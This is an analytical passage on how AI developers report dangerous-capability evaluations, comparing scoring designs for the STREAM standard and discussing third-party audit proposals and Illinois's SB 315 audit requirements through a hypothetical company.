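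Some of the missing details change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its earlier model o1, and stated that the models had to choose a single correct answer. In the harder version that the test's designers later recommended, models have to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI couldn't have compared its method with that later recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement.

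Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the researchers added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to rate only the reporting. They state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the score directly to judge whether a model is safe. A company would get a full point for disclosing that it gave its safety team one day to consider the results. Readers would have to look beyond the score to learn that the team had been rushed.

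### Time, expertise, appeals and manipulation

The four designs need different amounts of work and invite different kinds of manipulation:

| Design | Assessors' time | Expertise | Appeals | Likely manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before the grade | Experts read only the answers that pass | Needed for the grade | Easy for the gate, hard for the grade | Writing just enough to pass |
| Two separate scores | Experts read every answer | Needed for the quality grade | Easy for disclosure, hard for quality | Advertising only the better score |
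| Demanding yes/no item | Lowest | Needed mainly to write the standard | Easiest | Publishing a precise but useless limit |
| Levels tied to evidence | Moderate | Needed to write anchors and settle close cases | Fairly easy | Copying the wording of the top level |

Expert time is probably the largest cost. Suppose a rater scores ten companies on 20 items, and three experts each need half an hour to grade an answer. Grading all 200 answers would take 300 expert hours. If presence checks screened out half of the answers first, the experts would need only 150. The checks would add about 33 hours at ten minutes each, but the people doing them would need less training.

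Software could do some of that checking. The tool described in *Evaluation Cards* looks for gaps in the reporting of 101,843 test results from 5,816 models, far more than people could read. Checking whether a passage answers the question is much harder to automate, as the FMTI team found with its AI agent.

On appeal, Halden could challenge a 0 on the demanding yes/no item by pointing to the sentence that states its limit. A C would be harder to dispute. The experts could help by explaining what would have earned a B, such as a reason for the 40% limit.

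Companies can game a published standard by imitating its examples. STREAM provides a model answer for each criterion and a template to fill in. These save honest companies time, but a less honest company could adapt the same wording, and a rater would have only the document to judge from.

### What auditors could check

Reading Halden's answer cannot establish that it set its limit in January, ran the exercise properly or would cancel a release. STREAM allows some limited checking beyond the document. A company that withholds a sensitive detail can still earn credit by sharing it with an independent body that vouches for it. An audit would extend independent checking to the company's claims more generally.

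In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors with secure access to unpublished information verify companies' claims and judge their practices. The auditors might examine the model, training records and meeting minutes, and interview staff. At Halden, they could check the date on the document that set the limit and ask the safety director whether anyone had tried to change it.

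The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- Level 1 is the best of what outside assessors do now. They rely heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more unpublished information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company.
- At level 3, auditors would take still less on trust.
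- At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

An audit's assurance level describes how much confidence its conclusion deserves, not whether the conclusion is favorable. A level 2 audit could conclude with some confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Raters should therefore record the level and the conclusion separately, because a point for having had an audit would leave out the conclusion, which matters most.

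Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or rate AI models, including Apollo Research, METR and SaferAI. These organisations could get more work if audits became common. That is a reason to want evidence from trial audits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must check whether the company complies with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance. Violations can cost up to $1 million the first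 time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The law requires a company to follow its own safety framework (DLA Piper, 2026), and a specific promise is easier to audit than a vague one. If Halden's framework contained the specific answer, an auditor could look for any model that reached 40% and check whether Halden released it. If it contained the generic answer, the auditor would have to decide whether Halden's measures were "appropriate", and Halden could argue that almost any measures were.

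An audit of compliance could therefore reward vague frameworks, much as SB 53's penalties might. The Illinois law encourages companies to match the industry's best practices in their disclosures, but the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that it doesn't require this. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, reports that auditors must also look for "material gaps". An auditor could object that Halden has no measurable limit if these include gaps in the framework itself, but probably couldn't if they include only gaps between the framework and what Halden does.

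The auditor's independence is another difficulty, because the company chooses whom to hire. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying for audits.

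They also warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". An auditor could confirm that Halden has a framework, a safety director and a record of each test without asking whether the exercise was hard enough to reveal a dangerous model. To prevent this, they propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The Future of Life Institute similarly complained in its Summer 2026 index that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

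Brundage and colleagues think some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and they want a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Halden could pass its yearly audit in January and release a much more capable model in February. Unless something triggered another review, no auditor would examine that model until the following year.
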